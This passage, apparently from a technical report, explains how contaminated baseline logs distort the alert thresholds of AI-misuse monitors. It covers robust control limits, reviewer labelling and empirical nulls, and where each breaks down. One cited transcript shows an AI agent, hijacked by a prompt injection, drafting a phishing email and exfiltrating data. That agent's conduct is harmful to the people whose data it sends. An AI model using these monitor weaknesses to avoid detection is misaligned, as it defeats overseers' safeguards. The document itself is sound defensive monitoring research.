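Contamination can also cause the opposite error, called swamping, in which outliers distort the limits so that normal records fall outside them. *Outliagnostics* (2019) distinguishes masking from swamping by how deleting one outlier affects a second record. The outlier was masking the second record if that record now stands out, and swamping it if it now looks normal.

Shiau and Sun simulated a severe case in which 12 of the 30 samples had shifted upwards by 4 standard deviations. The routine discarded nearly all 12, but also discarded an average of 12.9 of the 18 good samples. The shifted samples had pulled the centre of the chart up to 1.6, which raised the lower limit to about 0.26, above the good samples' average of 0.

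Their solution is to discard only the most extreme sample, recalculate the limits, and repeat. In this example the bad samples lie 2.4 from the centre and the good ones 1.6, so the method discards the bad ones first and the centre moves back towards 0. This version rarely discarded good samples and found about as many bad ones as the earlier version.

Deleting records one at a time would not help a typical AI monitor, which has an upper limit but no lower one. Deleting a high-scoring record can only lower a limit based on the mean and standard deviation, so the operator would eventually delete every record above the first limit, whether one at a time or all at once. The lack of a lower limit also protects these monitors from the kind of swamping in the simulation. Monitors that measure distance from past traffic lack this protection. The model-extraction detector that flagged 62.7% of benign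 windows after attacks entered its reference pool was a case of swamping.

### Why engineers warn against automatic deletion

Jones-Farmer and colleagues call it unwise to delete points without investigating them, because little may be known about the process in Phase I and the model behind the limits could be wrong. Points outside the limits may then be ordinary variation, and deleting them makes the process look steadier than it is. But investigation is slow, which makes it tempting to skip, and *Guidelines for automating Phase I of control charts* (2020) notes that a modern factory may monitor hundreds of variables. The paper studies how wide the trial limits should be when deletion is part of an automated process.

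Even with the right model, some good points fall outside the limits by chance. Jones-Farmer and colleagues report that the probability of at least one false signal in a stable process rises from 0.078 with 30 samples to 0.126 with 50. If a log held a million benign scores and they were normally distributed, about 1,350 of them would exceed an upper limit set three standard deviations above the mean.

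Suspicion scores are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, and assuming the wrong distribution can make false signals more likely. Jones-Farmer and colleagues report that charts designed to have a 10% chance of any false signal had close to a 50% chance in some settings with heavy-tailed data. Two of them, with Zwetsloot, later advised against assuming a normal distribution at the start of Phase I.

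Percentile thresholds avoid that assumption but create a different problem for automatic deletion. Some records always exceed a percentile, so a rule that deletes everything above the threshold and recalculates never finishes. Each round on a clean baseline removes the top fraction α of benign records. After *k* rounds, the false-positive rate is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ⁺¹

With α = 0.1%, nine rounds would raise it to about 1%, ten times the target, without removing a single attack.

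An operator can safely remove some records without reading them if it selects them by source rather than by score. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend sorting data by source before Phase I begins, and give the example of separating real tweets from bot-written ones. An AI operator could likewise remove its own security tests and any accounts it has already banned for misuse. This changes the benign score distribution very little if those accounts contain few ordinary conversations.

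### Five ways to calibrate on contaminated data

Bashari and colleagues compared automatic deletion with several alternatives on nine datasets. Three were tables of space shuttle readings, credit card transactions and network connections. The other six used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as the benign data, with outliers from six other image collections. The experiments used 100 random splits of the data into training, calibration and test sets. Every method used the same detector, trained on data with the same contamination rate as the calibration set.

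- **Standard** calibrates on the contaminated data as they are.
- **Oracle** calibrates only on the benign records, which is impossible in practice but gives a benchmark.
- **Naive-Trim** deletes the highest-scoring records without looking at them. The experimenters told it the true share of outliers, so it always deleted the right number.
- **Small-Clean** labels 50 records at random and calibrates on the benign ones.
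- **Label-Trim** labels the 50 highest-scoring records and deletes only the confirmed outliers.

The table gives the averages over the six image datasets for a target false-positive rate of 1%. The catch rates are relative to Standard at the same contamination rate.

| Method | False-positive rate at 1% contamination | At 3% | At 5% | Relative catch rate at 1% contamination | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
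| Standard | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.96 |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 2.79 | 4.16 |
| Small-Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.79 |

Standard calibration flagged too few benign images, as the lemma on contaminated conformal p-values predicts. At 5% contamination, it caught about half as many outliers as Oracle did.

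Naive-Trim failed even though it was given the correct number of records to delete, because the detector scored some benign images higher than some outliers. Trimming therefore deleted some benign images and lowered the threshold too far. The false-positive rate rose to 3.6%. At 5% contamination, it would have stayed at 1% with a perfect detector and risen to about 6% with one that could not tell outliers from benign images, since the method would then have removed the top 5% of benign scores and flagged another 1% of the rest.

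Naive-Trim also caught the most outliers, but an operator with enough reviewers to handle more false alarms could choose a higher α instead. With automatic trimming, the false-positive rate depends on the detector's mistakes and on a guess about the number of attacks. Suppose a log of a million conversations contains 200 attacks, all scoring above the benign conversations, and the operator guesses 2,000. Deleting the top 2,000 removes 1,800 benign conversations, and a threshold set to flag 0.1% of the remainder has a false-positive rate of about 0.28%.

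Small-Clean never flagged anything, because with 50 or fewer baseline records the smallest possible p-value is about 2%, which is above the 1% target. Label-Trim also used 50 labels, but on the top-ranked records. It recovered all of the catch rate lost to contamination when the contamination level was 1%, about 94% of the loss at 3%, and about 82% at 5%.

These gains are relative, and the detector was weak. With textures as the outliers and 5% contamination, Standard caught 12.3% of them, Label-Trim about 21%, and even Oracle only about 22%. Label-Trim also did less well at a looser target of 2%, where it recovered only a little over half of the lost catch rate at 5% contamination. A 2% threshold on 3,000 images lies at about the 60th-highest score, further down the ranking than 50 labels reach.

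### How Label-Trim works

Label-Trim starts with a contaminated baseline of *n* records and enough reviewer time to label *m* of them. The operator scores all the records, and reviewers label the *m* highest-scoring ones. The operator then deletes those labeled as attacks and calculates conformal p-values from the remaining records. Unlike automatic trimming, this keeps the high-scoring benign records, which determine where the threshold should be.

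It is not obvious that the usual guarantee survives this. The reviewers have checked the top of the baseline and nothing else, so the baseline no longer matches a new record that nobody has checked. Bashari and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that the damage is small if *m* ≤ α(*n* + 1). In the notation used earlier for their lemma, the bound is

false-positive rate ≤ α + 1/(*n*₀ + 1) − E[ (*n*₁′/(*n*₀ + 1)) × (*c*′ − α) ]

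Here *n*₀ is the number of benign records in the baseline, *n*₁′ is the number of attacks left after cleaning, and *c*′ is the fraction of those attacks that score above the new threshold. If the reviewers find every attack, the last term is zero and the bound exceeds α by about one in a million for a log of a million conversations. If attacks remain and tend to score high, the false-positive rate falls below α again and the monitor keeps missing attacks.

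The proof compares Label-Trim with an imaginary version in which the new record joins the baseline before the reviewers start and they label one extra record. In that version, the new record is treated like every other benign record, so the usual ranking argument applies. The condition on *m* keeps the new threshold below all the labelled records, which is necessary to show that the real threshold is never lower than the imaginary one.

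For the image data, with 3,000 calibration records and a 1% target, the condition allows only 30 labels. The theorem doesn't cover the 50-label results in the table, although their false-positive rate stayed near its target. Bashari and colleagues attribute this to outliers that weren't designed to defeat the detector, but an AI operator cannot assume the same of attacks.

The condition also limits how much contamination the method can remove. With a million records and α = 0.1%, it allows 1,000 labels. The next table shows the effect of using all 1,000, assuming that every attack scores higher than every benign conversation and that reviewers make no mistakes.

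| Attacks in the baseline | Benign records among the 1,000 reviewed | False-positive rate before and after | Catch rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1%, 0.1% | 100%, 100% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.05%, 0.1% | 100%, 100% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0%, 0.1% | 100%, 100% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0%, 0% | 50%, almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0%, 0% | 10%, 20% |

With 10,000 attacks, one batch of labels only doubles a very low catch rate. Reviewers could keep labelling batches until benign records appear. This is the engineers' routine with a percentile in place of three standard deviations, and it ends because reviewers delete only what they recognise as attacks. It needs about 11,000 labels here, eleven times what the theorem covers.

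### Can reviewers recognise an attack?

Label-Trim assumes that the labels are correct. Bashari and colleagues' experiments met this assumption because the datasets came with correct labels. But reviewers of AI traffic often have to infer what a user intended. Alfano and colleagues describe the line between legitimate defence and prohibited attack in cybersecurity as often highly nuanced. In their scheme, writing a patch is always harmless and stealing credentials is always harmful, but scanning a network is harmful only if the purpose is malicious.

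A language model labels the data by answering a fixed series of policy questions about each passage, using the conversation up to that point. When an answer is uncertain, it moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. A passage gets a label only if every branch leads to the same verdict.

Operators who clean a baseline also have to decide whether to keep records they cannot classify. Suppose reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring of a million conversations and find 300 attacks, 500 benign conversations and 200 they cannot decide on. After deleting the attacks, if the operator keeps the undecided conversations, a 0.1% threshold falls at about the 1,300th-highest score in the original log. If the operator deletes them too, it falls at about the 1,500th. Provided that the unread conversations down to that point are benign, the false-positive rate with either threshold is between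 0.08% and 0.12%, whatever the undecided conversations really are. Calculating both thresholds shows how much the undecided conversations matter. They matter little here, but would matter much more if they made up most of the top 1,000.

The operator also has to decide whether failed attacks count as attacks, for example when someone plants an instruction in an email and the agent refuses to follow it. Pramod and colleagues count such runs as benign, which makes sense for a monitor that judges the agent's actions. But a monitor that also reads incoming messages may give these runs high scores, and returning them to the baseline as benign would keep its threshold high. The operator has to use the same definition of an attack for the monitor, the reviewers and the catch rate.

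Reviewers also need enough context. In one of Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A reviewer who saw only part of that transcript could easily misjudge it.

Random mistakes by reviewers do limited damage. If the top 1,000 records contain 500 attacks and reviewers miss a fifth of them, the false-positive rate is 0.09% instead of 0.1%. If they instead find every attack but mistake half of the 500 benign records for attacks, it rises to about 0.125%. Consistent mistakes are more serious because if no reviewer recognises a certain kind of attack, every example of it goes back into the baseline labelled benign, and further rounds of review will not remove it.

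### Do attacks score high?

Reading from the top of the ranking finds attacks only if the monitor ranks them high. Pramod and colleagues' best action-based monitors had an AUC of 0.95 on split-up harmful tasks and 0.99 on prompt injections, so most attacks would be near the top. The monitors that judged content had an AUC of only 0.52 on injections. They would rank injections almost at random, so reading the top 1,000 records would be little better than reading 1,000 chosen at random.

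Even a decent monitor scores some attacks too low to flag. When allowed to flag 5% of benign traces, Alfano and colleagues' probe missed 6.9% of harmful passages, and a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 missed 27.3%. Leaving such low-scoring attacks in the baseline does little harm to the calibration, because they have little effect on a percentile threshold. However, the monitor will miss similar attacks in live traffic even if the baseline is cleaned.

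A second signal may find what the monitor's own score does not. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, analyses filters that delete calibration records according to a separate suspicion score. If the filter keeps a fraction *p*_c of clean records and *p*_d of contaminated ones, the contamination rate afterwards is

ε′ = ε*p*_d / [(1 − ε)*p*_c + ε*p*_d]

A filter that keeps 99% of benign records and 20% of attacks would reduce contamination from 5% to about 1%. If a filter keeps the same share of both, the contamination rate ε doesn't change.

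Wang adds that a good filter should be no more likely to delete benign records with high scores on the measure being calibrated than other benign records. Automatic trimming by the monitor's own score breaks this rule, since every benign record it deletes has a high score. A filter based on something unrelated to the score, such as account age, could delete 1% of benign records with almost no effect on the threshold.

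In one of Wang's simulations, the contaminated records had low scores on the calibrated measure but looked unusual in other ways. With 20% contamination and a target of excluding 10% of clean test points, the uncleaned threshold excluded 12.9%. A filter that used the other features reduced this to 10.5%, close to the 10.2% from clean calibration data. The filter did almost nothing in a test on US census records, with Californians as the clean population and people from other states as the contamination. It kept about 95% of each group and changed the share of clean test points within the threshold by at most 0.05 percentage points. That share was already close to its target, so the filter had little to correct, but the test shows how a filter fails when contaminated records look like ordinary ones, as an attacker imitating normal users would try to make them.

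### Using review results to check the threshold

Reviewers who read alerts also produce evidence about the baseline, even if nobody set out to clean it. A review queue made up almost entirely of real attacks is a sign that the threshold is too high. If the threshold flags a fraction α of the log and a fraction *q* of the flagged records are attacks, then

false-positive rate = α(1 − *q*)/(1 − ε)

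When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate is close to α(1 − *q*). If α = 0.1% and 95% of the flagged records are attacks, the rate is about 0.005%, a twentieth of α. An operator with a 0.1% budget for benign traffic can therefore lower the threshold and catch more attacks without exceeding the budget.

Reviewers can do this check on a random sample of the queue. Suppose they read a random 100 of 1,000 flagged records and all 100 are attacks. The operator can then be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the flagged records are benign, which puts the false-positive rate below about 0.003%.

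In live traffic, the number of benign alerts matters more than the share of alerts that are attacks. If a service with a correct threshold receives a million benign conversations and 20,000 attacks in a day, the monitor might raise 1,000 false alarms and 19,000 true ones. Then 95% of the alerts are attacks, but the false-positive rate is only 0.1%. Dividing benign alerts by total traffic gives roughly that rate.

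Reviewers can also read a few dozen records from just below the threshold. In the log with 2,000 attacks and a threshold that flags 1,000 records, the next thousand records are all attacks, so a sample of them would immediately show that the threshold misses attacks. Finding only benign records there is weaker evidence that the rest of the log is clean, because low-scoring attacks could be anywhere in it. A random sample of the log is unlikely to resolve this, because if one record in 500 is an attack, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two.

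## Control limits that resist outliers

Reviewers can only remove the attacks they find and recognise from a baseline. Robust statistical methods instead keep every record and calculate the limits from quantities that a minority of bad records can barely change. These methods need no labels, but they assume a shape for the distribution of benign scores, and the threshold depends heavily on that assumption at the small flag rates used for AI monitors.

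### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. Rousseeuw's course slides, *Robust Statistics* (2019), define it as *m*/*n*, where *n* is the number of records and *m* is the fewest that must be replaced with arbitrary values to move the estimate without limit. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) instead adds bad records to the good ones, which is closer to what happens in a log.

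A single record can move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/*n*, or practically zero. *Development of robust X-bar charts with unequal sample sizes* (Park, Ouyang and Wang, 2022) makes the same point about the standard deviation. The median breaks down only when about half the records are bad. No estimate that shifts and scales with the data can do better, because past that point nothing in the data distinguishes the outliers from the regular records.

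Many monitor scores run from 0 to 1, so no estimate can go to infinity. For these scores, breakdown means that bad records can push the threshold to the top of the scale, where the monitor flags nothing.

Rousseeuw illustrates the difference with the incomes of ten people on a logarithmic scale. Nine lie between 9.52 and 10.47, and the tenth is 15.21. The tenth raises the mean from 9.97 to 10.49 and the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68. As a result, it lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, below the usual cutoff of three. No value in a sample of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. The tenth income lies 31 units from the median when the unit is a rescaled interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data).

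### Limits from the median and the MAD

The usual robust replacement for the standard deviation is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the records' distances from their median. For normal data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation.

In the running example, benign scores follow N(0,1), and attacks that follow N(4,1) make up 5% of the baseline. The robust limit works out as follows:

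- median ≈ 0.066
- MAD ≈ 0.718
- rescaled MAD = 1.4826 × 0.718 ≈ 1.065
- limit = 0.066 + 3 × 1.065 ≈ 3.26

The monitor then catches 77% of attacks, compared with 43% under the ordinary limit of 4.18 and 84% with a clean baseline. Its false-positive rate is about 0.056%, compared with 0.135% with a clean baseline.

Half of the baseline must lie below the median, and almost no attacks do, so the median rises to the point where 50/95, or 52.6%, of benign records lie below it. By Rousseeuw's formula, the median's largest possible error at this contamination rate is also 0.066, so no other attack scores could have moved it further. The MAD grows for a similar reason. Raising the attacks' average score from 4 to 10 would push the ordinary limit to 7.7 but leave the robust one at about 3.26, so blatant attacks no longer mask subtle ones under the robust limit.

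The number of attacks still matters a great deal, though:

| Share of attacks in the baseline | Limit from mean and standard deviation | Catch rate | Limit from median and MAD | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 84% | 3.00 | 84% |
| 1% | 3.27 | 77% | 3.05 | 83% |
| 5% | 4.18 | 43% | 3.26 | 77% |
| 10% | 5.09 | 14% | 3.57 | 67% |
| 20% | 6.46 | 0.7% | 4.46 | 32% |
| 40% | 8.20 | about 0% | 8.61 | about 0% |

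At 40% contamination, still below the breakdown point of 50%, the robust limit is useless and even slightly higher than the ordinary one. Below the breakdown point, the estimate is only guaranteed to stay finite, so the breakdown point is a poor guide to how much contamination a monitor can tolerate, which is nearer 10% in this example.

Robust estimates are also less precise on clean data. Rousseeuw reports that the MAD has an efficiency of 37% on normal data, so it needs about 2.7 times as many records as the standard deviation to reach the same precision. The Qn estimator, which uses the distances between pairs of records, reaches 82% with the same 50% breakdown point. The loss of precision might matter with a few hundred agent runs, but it hardly matters with a million conversations.

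### Scattered and localised contamination

The most detailed test of such limits comes from manufacturing. In *A Robust Standard Deviation Control Chart*, Schoonhoven and Does (2012) studied a chart that tracks the spread of a process. An engineer measures a small group of items (a subgroup) at a time and plots the standard deviation of the measurements. The chart's limits depend on an estimate of the standard deviation under normal operation, calculated from past subgroups, some of which may be contaminated.

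Following earlier work by Tatum, they separate scattered disturbances, which can affect any single reading, from localised ones, which affect every reading in a subgroup. AI logs plausibly contain both. Prompt injections that reach many ordinary customers would be scattered across accounts, while an account used only for attacks would be a localised disturbance.

Ordinary estimates pool the standard deviations of all the subgroups. The best method overall in the study combined two kinds of screening:

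1. Estimate the spread from the average distance of readings from their subgroup's median.
2. Discard subgroups whose interquartile range falls outside limits based on that estimate, then recalculate, until none do.
3. Subtract each subgroup's median from its readings, discard single readings more than three standard deviations out, and repeat until none remain.
4. Estimate the standard deviation from what is left.

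Step 2 uses the interquartile range because one extreme reading barely changes it. A rule based on the full range would discard a whole subgroup because of one outlier. The method still deletes records repeatedly, but it starts from a less distorted estimate than the ordinary routine.

Schoonhoven and Does simulated 50 past subgroups, of five or nine readings each, with 6% contamination. They measured the accuracy of each estimate over 50,000 simulation runs, then calculated the average run length, which is the average number of new subgroups up to a chart's first alarm. The table shows the average run lengths for subgroups of five after the process's true standard deviation has risen by 40%, so lower numbers are better. All the charts had an average run length of about 370 for a stable process when the past data were clean.

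| Contamination in the past data | Pooled standard deviation | Tatum's robust estimate | Screening subgroups by range | Combined screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Scattered, symmetric | 303 | 34.7 | 50.1 | 25.6 |
| Scattered, upward only | 266 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Localised | 308 | 23.5 | 18.7 | 20.4 |
| Scattered, with a shifted mean | 335 | 72.8 | 207 | 63.5 |

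On clean data, the combined method performs almost as well as the ordinary chart. With scattered symmetric contamination, the ordinary chart takes 303 subgroups to signal instead of 17.5, while the combined method takes 25.6.

The figure of 303 arises because the contaminated readings inflate the estimated standard deviation. In this case 6% of readings come from a distribution written as N(0,4), and the results suggest the 4 is a standard deviation rather than a variance. Pooling these readings with the good ones gives an estimated standard deviation of about √(1 + 0.06 × 15) = 1.38, so a process whose standard deviation has risen to 1.4 looks almost exactly normal. On average, the contaminated chart signals sooner for a stable process (297 subgroups) than for one whose standard deviation has risen by 20% (425).

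When contamination fills whole subgroups, screening by range alone does slightly better than the combined method, with an average run length of 18.7 against 20.4. The combined method does worst when the outliers have a shifted mean. This case is the most like an AI monitor's, since the outliers follow N(4,1), as the attacks do in the running example. The published average for this case, 63.5, may be a misprint. The paper gives the same number for the standard deviation, which is clearly larger than the average in the method's other contaminated cases. Even at 63.5, the combined method beats every alternative in the table.

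The paper also applies the methods to real data consisting of 20 subgroups, each with four melt index readings for a polyethylene compound. The pooled standard deviation is 10.14 and the combined method gives 6.87, so the ordinary limits would be nearly 50% wider. But the combined method discarded three subgroups only because rounding made their two middle readings equal, which gave an interquartile range of zero, below the lower limit. One of these subgroups contained the most extreme reading in the data, 280, yet the method discarded it for having too little spread. Another, with readings of 238, 240, 240 and 243, looks ordinary. Schoonhoven and Does say the data set is too small to show which estimate is best.

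In *A robust Xbar control chart*, a follow-up on charts for the process mean, Schoonhoven and Does (2013) report that the choice of spread estimate matters more than the choice of centre. The same is true in the running example, where contamination raises the robust limit by 0.26. The median contributes 0.07 of that increase and the MAD contributes the rest.

### Why robust limits cannot see the far tail

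The median and the MAD describe the middle of the data, but an AI monitor's threshold lies at the extreme top, for example at the 99.9th percentile. *When large n is not enough* (2015) gives the breakdown point of the *p*-th quantile as the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is 50% for the median but only α for the score that a fraction α of records exceed, which makes it 0.1% for the 99.9th percentile.

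The reason is the same as for the earlier limit on the catch rate. With α = 0.1% and a million conversations, if slightly more than 1,000 attacks have the highest scores, the threshold falls among those scores, and raising them raises the threshold. Moving the median in the same way would take half a million attacks.

Extreme thresholds remain fragile when a monitor combines several scores. Avella-Medina and González-Sanz (2024), in *On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles*, studied a generalisation of quantiles to several dimensions, in which nested contours surround a central point. The central point has a breakdown point of 50%, and a point on the contour of order τ has a breakdown point of τ. Contours far enough out to flag one record in a thousand are therefore as fragile as the single-score percentile.

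The median-based limit did well at 5% contamination because it used the middle of the data, not the tail, to estimate the centre and spread. It was then set at three times the spread from the centre. The false-positive rate at that distance follows from assuming that benign scores are normally distributed, which they were in the running example. The percentile threshold did far worse on the same baseline, but it needed no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

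### The price of a wrong shape

Suppose an operator wants α = 0.1% and sets the limit at the median plus 3.09 rescaled MADs, which is correct if the scores are normally distributed. The next table shows the results of applying this rule to four benign distributions, with no attacks in the baseline.

| Benign scores | Robust limit | False-positive rate | Threshold that would give 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
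| Normal, N(0,1) | 3.09 | 0.1% | 3.09 |
| Heavy-tailed (*t* with 3 degrees of freedom) | 3.50 | 2.0% | 10.2 |
| Skewed (exponential with mean 1) | 2.90 | 5.5% | 6.91 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.65 | 0% | 0.999 |

If the scores have heavy tails, the monitor would flag about 20,000 of a million benign conversations instead of 1,000. If the scores are uniform, it would never flag anything, because the limit lies above the highest possible score. The operator could not detect either mistake from the median and the MAD alone.

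Simulations of control charts show the same failure. In *A Distribution-Free phase I control chart for subgroup scale* (2010), Jones-Farmer and colleagues describe a range chart designed to have a 0.10 probability of any false signal across 30 past subgroups of five. The actual probability was 0.215 on normal data and 0.918 on data from the same heavy-tailed *t* distribution. The heavy tail therefore explains most of the excess, but not all of it. The paper proposes a chart based on ranks instead, which kept its false-alarm probability near the target on both normal and non-normal data. But that chart tests whether some past subgroups vary more than others, so it can't show how high a benign score can go.

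Transforming the scores can help, but choosing the transformation requires knowing the shape of the tail. In the exponential example, taking the cube root of every score before calculating the limit lowers the false-positive rate from 5.5% to 0.08%, close to the target. The cube root doesn't change how the conversations rank, so a percentile threshold would flag the same ones. The robust limit flags fewer benign conversations because the cube root makes exponential data nearly normal. An operator who didn't know that the benign scores were exponential would have no reason to pick the cube root over the square root or the logarithm.

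Rousseeuw describes an adjustment for skewed data that uses the medcouple, a robust measure of skewness with a breakdown point of 25%. The adjustment widens the outlier limit on the side with the longer tail. However, its formula has fixed constants and no setting for α, so it cannot be tuned to give one false alarm in a thousand.

A robust limit is still useful for comparison with the percentile threshold. In the running example, the robust limit is 3.26 and the percentile threshold is about 5.9. With clean heavy-tailed scores, they are 3.50 and 10.2. The percentile threshold is well above the robust limit in both cases, but attacks cause the gap in the first and ordinary users cause it in the second. Reviewers can identify the cause by reading a sample of the records that score between the two limits.

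#### Discrete and tied scores

When a text monitor rates conversations from 1 to 10, most benign ones may get the same very low score, which makes the MAD zero. Suppose 52% of benign conversations score 1, 30% score 2, 10% score 3, and the rest score higher. The median is 1, and the MAD is 0 because more than half the scores equal the median. The limit is then 1 whatever the multiplier, and the monitor flags the 48% of benign conversations that score above 1.

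Adding high-scoring attacks until they make up 4% of the log lowers the share of records that score 1 to 49.9%, which moves the median from 1 to 2 and the MAD from 0 to 1. With the 3.09 multiplier, the limit rises from 1 to about 6.6. Rousseeuw calls the collapse of a spread estimate to zero "implosion" and the effect of a huge outlier on the standard deviation "explosion". He also notes that the usual breakdown points hold under weak conditions such as the absence of ties, but nearly all ratings on a ten-point scale are tied.

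A probe that produces a continuous probability avoids exact ties, but its benign scores may cluster near zero with a long upper tail, which is the skewed case in the table. Before using any limit based on the median, an operator should plot the scores and check that the MAD is not at or near zero.

### Efron's empirical null

Geneticists often test thousands of genes at once for a link to a disease. They give each gene a z-value, which should follow N(0,1) if the gene has no link. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, found data sets in which most genes plainly did not follow that distribution. He proposed estimating the distribution of unlinked genes, which he calls the empirical null, from the data. The same mixture of two populations describes a contaminated log, with benign records in place of unlinked genes.

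Efron's method uses only the central peak of the histogram. The logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola, so he fits a parabola to the logarithm of the smoothed histogram near the peak. The parabola's position gives the mean of the null distribution, its curvature gives the standard deviation, and its height gives the share of cases that belong to the null. For an AI monitor, that share would be an estimate of 1 − ε.

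Fitting a curve to the histogram near 0 can work better than using the median and the MAD. In the running example, attacks centred on 4 add almost nothing to that part of the histogram, so the fitted curve would have a standard deviation very close to 1. This would put the limit at about 3.0, which catches 84% of attacks. The fit would also give an estimated contamination rate of about 5%. Attacks still affect the MAD because it depends on the share of records within a certain distance of the median, and every attack adds to the total number of records.

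The choice of null can change a study's conclusions. In a breast cancer study of 3,226 genes, the central peak was wider than N(0,1), and switching to the empirical null cut the number of discoveries from 107 to 0. In an HIV study of 7,680 genes, the peak was narrower than N(0,1), with a fitted standard deviation of about 0.75, and the same switch raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

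Efron assumes that the null is normal, that at least 90% of cases belong to it, and that most cases near the centre do too. An attack that scores like an ordinary conversation violates the last assumption and gets counted as benign. In Efron's simulation, 10% of cases were not null, and their z-values averaged 3. The parabola fit estimated the standard deviation well, averaging 1.02 instead of 1, but put the null share at 92% instead of 90%. The extra fitting also makes standard errors two to three times as large near the point where a case becomes worth reporting.

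This approach has a limit even when benign scores follow a normal distribution exactly. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, studied whether a procedure that estimates the null can match one that knows it. Both procedures set the threshold so that, on average, false flags make up no more than a chosen share of all flags. If the number of contaminated records is far below *n*/log *n*, where *n* is the total number of records, estimating the null from the median and the MAD is good enough. If it is far above, no procedure that has to estimate the null can both control false flags and catch as many outliers as the one that knows it. For a million records, *n*/log *n* is about 72,000, or 7%, though the theorem gives only the order of magnitude. The result applies to the worst possible arrangement of outliers, so a particular log with 10%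 contamination may be easier, but attackers can look for bad arrangements.

An operator can do better by assuming that attacks only raise scores. Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection*, give the example of pollution sensors in a city, where local sources can push readings above the background level but never below it. The lowest readings are then the least contaminated, and a normally distributed background can be estimated from them even when more than half of the readings are contaminated. A simple version for the running example uses the scores that 2.3% and 15.9% of the baseline fall below. In a normal distribution, these lie two and one standard deviations below the mean, so together they give estimates of the mean and standard deviation. The resulting limit is about 3.08, and the catch rate is 82%.

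For monitor scores, that approach uses the lowest scores to estimate how far the highest benign scores reach. If half of the conversations score exactly 1 out of 10, both of those percentiles equal 1 and the estimated spread is zero. When scores are skewed, the lower tail is short and is a poor guide to the upper one. Efron's parabola is also unreliable here, since ten bars are too few to fit it well and a peak at the bottom of the scale has only one side. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) does not require the null to be normal but still requires it to be symmetric.

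Real data can violate these assumptions. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) compared several null distributions on one set of protein measurements. A null based on the MAD gave 102 discoveries. Efron's method, applied to proteins that should show no effect, gave 240, and using those proteins' scores directly, without assuming a shape, gave 214. The normal curve did not fit those proteins very well. The researchers could see this only because they had a group they believed to be clean.

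### Several scores at once

If an operator scores every conversation with both a probe and a text monitor, and the two scores usually rise and fall together, a conversation with a fairly high probe score and a low text score could be unusual even if neither score is extreme. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a combination is. It is the distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for the spread of each score and the correlation between them. The ordinary version uses the means and the covariance matrix, a table of the scores' variances and covariances, so outliers distort it just as they distort a single standard deviation.

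The minimum covariance determinant is a robust replacement. As *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) explains, it finds the *h* of *n* records whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. For two scores, this is the covariance matrix that defines the smallest ellipse. The average of those records becomes the centre, and their covariance matrix, multiplied by a constant, becomes the measure of spread. With *p* scores, setting *h* to about (*n* + *p* + 1)/2 gives the highest possible breakdown point, close to 50%. A larger *h* makes the estimate more precise but less robust, as *Robust Causal Analysis of Linear Cyclic Systems With Hidden Confounders* (2024) notes. An operator who is confident that attacks make up well under 10% of a million records could set *h* to 900,000. Jones-Farmer and colleagues cite a comparison that favoured this method when there were many outliers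 and a related method, the minimum-volume ellipsoid, when there were few.

The constant in the spread estimate and the usual cutoff for the distance both assume normal data. For two normal scores, a cutoff of 3.72 puts 0.1% of benign records outside the limit, but that percentage is wrong if the scores have heavy tails. The distance also ignores direction. A conversation that both monitors rate as unusually harmless can lie as far from the centre as an attack, so an operator would want to flag only distant records on the suspicious side.

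*Log-Ratio Propagation on the Simplex* (2026) points out that the breakdown point counts whole records rather than individual scores. This matters if individual monitors sometimes fail, for example by recording a zero when they time out. If each of seven monitors independently gives a wrong score on 10% of conversations, 52% of conversations will have at least one wrong score. That is more than the method can withstand, even though 90% of the individual scores are correct.

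Ties can also make a covariance estimate break down. If more than half of the records have the same value on one score, the estimate's spread in that direction shrinks to zero. Two-stage monitors can easily produce such data. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. If the log recorded the classifier's score as zero for the rest, the *h* most compact records would all have zeros, and any exchange the classifier had scored would appear infinitely far from normal.

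Restricting the calculation to exchanges that have both scores avoids the zeros but increases the proportion of attacks in the data. If 1% of all exchanges are attacks and the probe sends 90% of those attacks to the second stage, attacks make up about 16% of the exchanges that reach that stage.

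## When past data cannot determine a safe threshold

Every remedy so far has added something to the log. Reviewers supplied labels, and robust limits relied on an assumed shape for the benign scores. An operator who has only the scores cannot work out the right threshold by any method. The argument has five steps:

1. The operator sees the scores of all past traffic, but not which records are attacks.
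2. The operator does not know ε, the share of records that are attacks.
3. The operator does not know the distribution of the attacks' scores.
4. Many benign distributions are therefore consistent with the same log.
5. For a given α, those distributions put the threshold in different places.

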